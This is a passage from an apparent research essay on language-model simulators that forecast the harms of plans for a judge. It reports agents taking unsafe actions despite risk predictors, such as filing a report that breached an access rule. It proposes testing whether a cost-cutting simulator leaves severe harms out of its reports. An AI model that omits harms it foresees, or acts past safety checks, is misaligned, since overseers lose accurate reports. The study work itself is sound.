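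These models are now old, but Zhao and colleagues found similar problems in newer ones. When consulting the predictor was optional in the digital tasks, agents did so in 25% to 47% of runs and usually changed their next action afterwards. But they corrected an unsafe action to a safe one at most 20% of the time. In one run, an agent consulted the predictor about a compliance report it was ready to submit, received a risk score of zero and filed the report. The evaluator recorded a breach of an access rule.

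Another agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The enforced check blocked the action and returned an instruction to switch off the strip first. The agent tried, but the simulated strip had no working switch. When the agent proposed pouring again, the predictor's output included the fact that the strip was still live but gave the action a risk of 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, so the system allowed it. The run failed both the safety check and the task. The failure came from the risk score, since the prediction had included the hazard.

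A judge that ignored the predictions would also distort a test of Sun and colleagues' claim. If the manager closed the telephone line whatever the list contained, replacing the simulator would never change the decision, so the simulator's values would appear not to matter.

### A direct test of the claim

None of these experiments varies the simulator's values while holding its knowledge constant, which is also what Sun and colleagues left untested. The following design is a proposal for doing so. It keeps the judge fixed and swaps between three simulators built from the same model:

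- the base model;
- the aligned version, which has learned to prefer what most people prefer;
- a cost-cutting version, which has had the same instruction training but has learned the preferences of someone who cares only about what the office spends.

The most important comparison is between the aligned and cost-cutting versions. The base model differs from both in many other ways, including how well it follows a format, so all three would need the same worked examples of a completed list. Researchers should train the cost-cutting version on choices between outcomes and never on slanted forecasts, which would directly teach it to leave things out. After training, they should check that it does prefer cheaper outcomes.

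Each simulator would answer every case twice, once with only the proposal and once with an added paragraph about what the manager cares about. If the cost-cutting version leaves out the lost claims the first time but includes them the second time, it needed information about the manager's values but didn't have to share them. If it still leaves them out with the paragraph, while the aligned version includes them, its preferences are probably affecting its report. If all three simulators do equally well without the paragraph, Sun and colleagues' claim holds for cases of this kind.

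The judge could be a panel of people or a model with a written table of severities. The researchers should hide which simulator produced each list and set the same maximum length for every list. Before the main test, they should add a severe harm to some lists and remove one from others. If the judge's decisions don't change, that judge is unsuitable for the test.

### Separating values from forecasting skill

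Training a model towards other values could also make it a worse forecaster, so the researchers should match the simulators' accuracy on neutral questions, such as how many forms an office will process or whether new software will arrive on time. These questions should be similar in structure to the test questions, because the advantage of base models in the games that Shapira and colleagues used depended on the number of rounds. Simulators that predict single decisions equally well may not be equally good at predicting how callers react over several months.

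If the two versions don't perform equally well on neutral questions, the researchers can subtract that difference from the difference on questions about harm. Suppose the aligned version has Brier scores of 0.12 on neutral questions and 0.14 on questions about harm, and the cost-cutting version has 0.13 and 0.20. The differences are 0.01 and 0.06, which leaves 0.05 to be explained by something other than general forecasting skill.

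The cases should be real decisions whose results are available to the researchers but not to the models. Choosing events from after a model's official cutoff date may not be enough. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that models sometimes contain information about later events. The aligned version's extra training might also have included more recent text than the base model's training.

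Letting the simulators search the web creates another leak. *LEAF* (Tan, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) reduced leaks of future information in its forecasting benchmark from 8.6% to 1.6%, according to an audit by 47 specialists. In *OracleProto* (2026), a similar test, 1.37% of 10,000 filtered search results still revealed something that happened after the cutoff. At that rate, a simulator that read 20 results would have a 24% chance of seeing at least one leak, assuming the leaks were independent. Giving every simulator the same fixed set of documents, all written before the decision, would be safer.

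Cases already settled also tend to involve quick effects. A test that used only the first six months after each closure would provide little evidence about the slow harms that Sun and colleagues wanted to predict. Investigators would also have to look for unreported harms, for example by contacting people who had stopped claiming. They should finish their list of harms before seeing any forecasts.

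### What to compare

The main measure should be the simulator's recall on the harms that the investigators found and the judge rated severe. With this measure, a simulator can't make up for missing the lost claims by correctly predicting the wear on the handsets.

The researchers should also compare each simulator's ranking with the judge's. Kendall's tau does this by taking every pair of items and checking whether the two rankings put them in the same order:

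τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

Suppose the manager ranks four consequences in this order: lost income, late payments, bad press, worn handsets. The simulator's order is bad press, late payments, lost income, worn handsets. Of the six pairs of consequences, the rankings agree on the three that include worn handsets and disagree on the other three, so τ = (3 − 3) / 6 = 0. τ is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for exactly opposite ones.

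Tau treats every pair as equally important, which can be misleading when the judge sees only the top two items. If the simulator swaps only the manager's first and second items, τ is 0.67 and the judge still sees both. Swapping only the second and third gives the same τ, but the judge reads about the bad press instead of the late payments.

For this reason, the researchers should also count reversed decisions. The judge would decide each case using the simulator's list and, separately, using the investigators' full list. A decision is reversed if the two differ. The researchers should count harmful plans the judge wrongly approves separately from good plans the judge wrongly rejects. Otherwise, a simulator that always predicted disaster could look excellent, just as the inverted predictions did.

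### How many cases are enough

Suppose the cost-cutting simulator never misses a severe harm that the aligned version lists. Whether this is good evidence depends on how many cases the researchers tried. If the true rate of such misses is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

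(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

If the researchers find no misses in 100 cases, they can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 3%. If they find none in 300, the limit is about 1%.

Medical researchers use this "rule of three" for side effects that never appeared in a drug trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also recommends asking how thoroughly the trial's researchers looked for them. The same question applies here, because investigators who overlook a harm can't record that the simulator missed it.

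A case counts towards n only if it has a severe harm that the aligned version listed. If one proposal in five contains such a harm, 300 cases require about 1,500 proposals. The cases also have to be independent, so ten harms from each of 30 office closures don't count as 300 cases. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also works for subgroups. If only 50 of the 300 cases involve people who read with difficulty, the limit for that group is about 6%, even if the simulator missed nothing.

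If the simulators miss some harms, the most informative cases are those where one simulator lists the harm and the other doesn't. Suppose the cost-cutting version misses 20 harms that the aligned version lists, and the aligned version misses 5 that the cost-cutting version lists. If the two were equally good, each of these 25 cases would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would happen only about 0.4% of the time. A split of 7 to 5 would not show that the simulators were equally good, because a real difference could easily go undetected with so few cases.

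The judge's values also determine how low the limit needs to be. A 1% chance of missing a harm may be acceptable for late payments but not for a month without benefits across a region. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 would take 30,000 independent cases without a miss, far more than anyone is likely to find in the records of public offices. Researchers could add invented cases with planted disasters, which might reveal a blind spot but wouldn't show how often it matters in practice.
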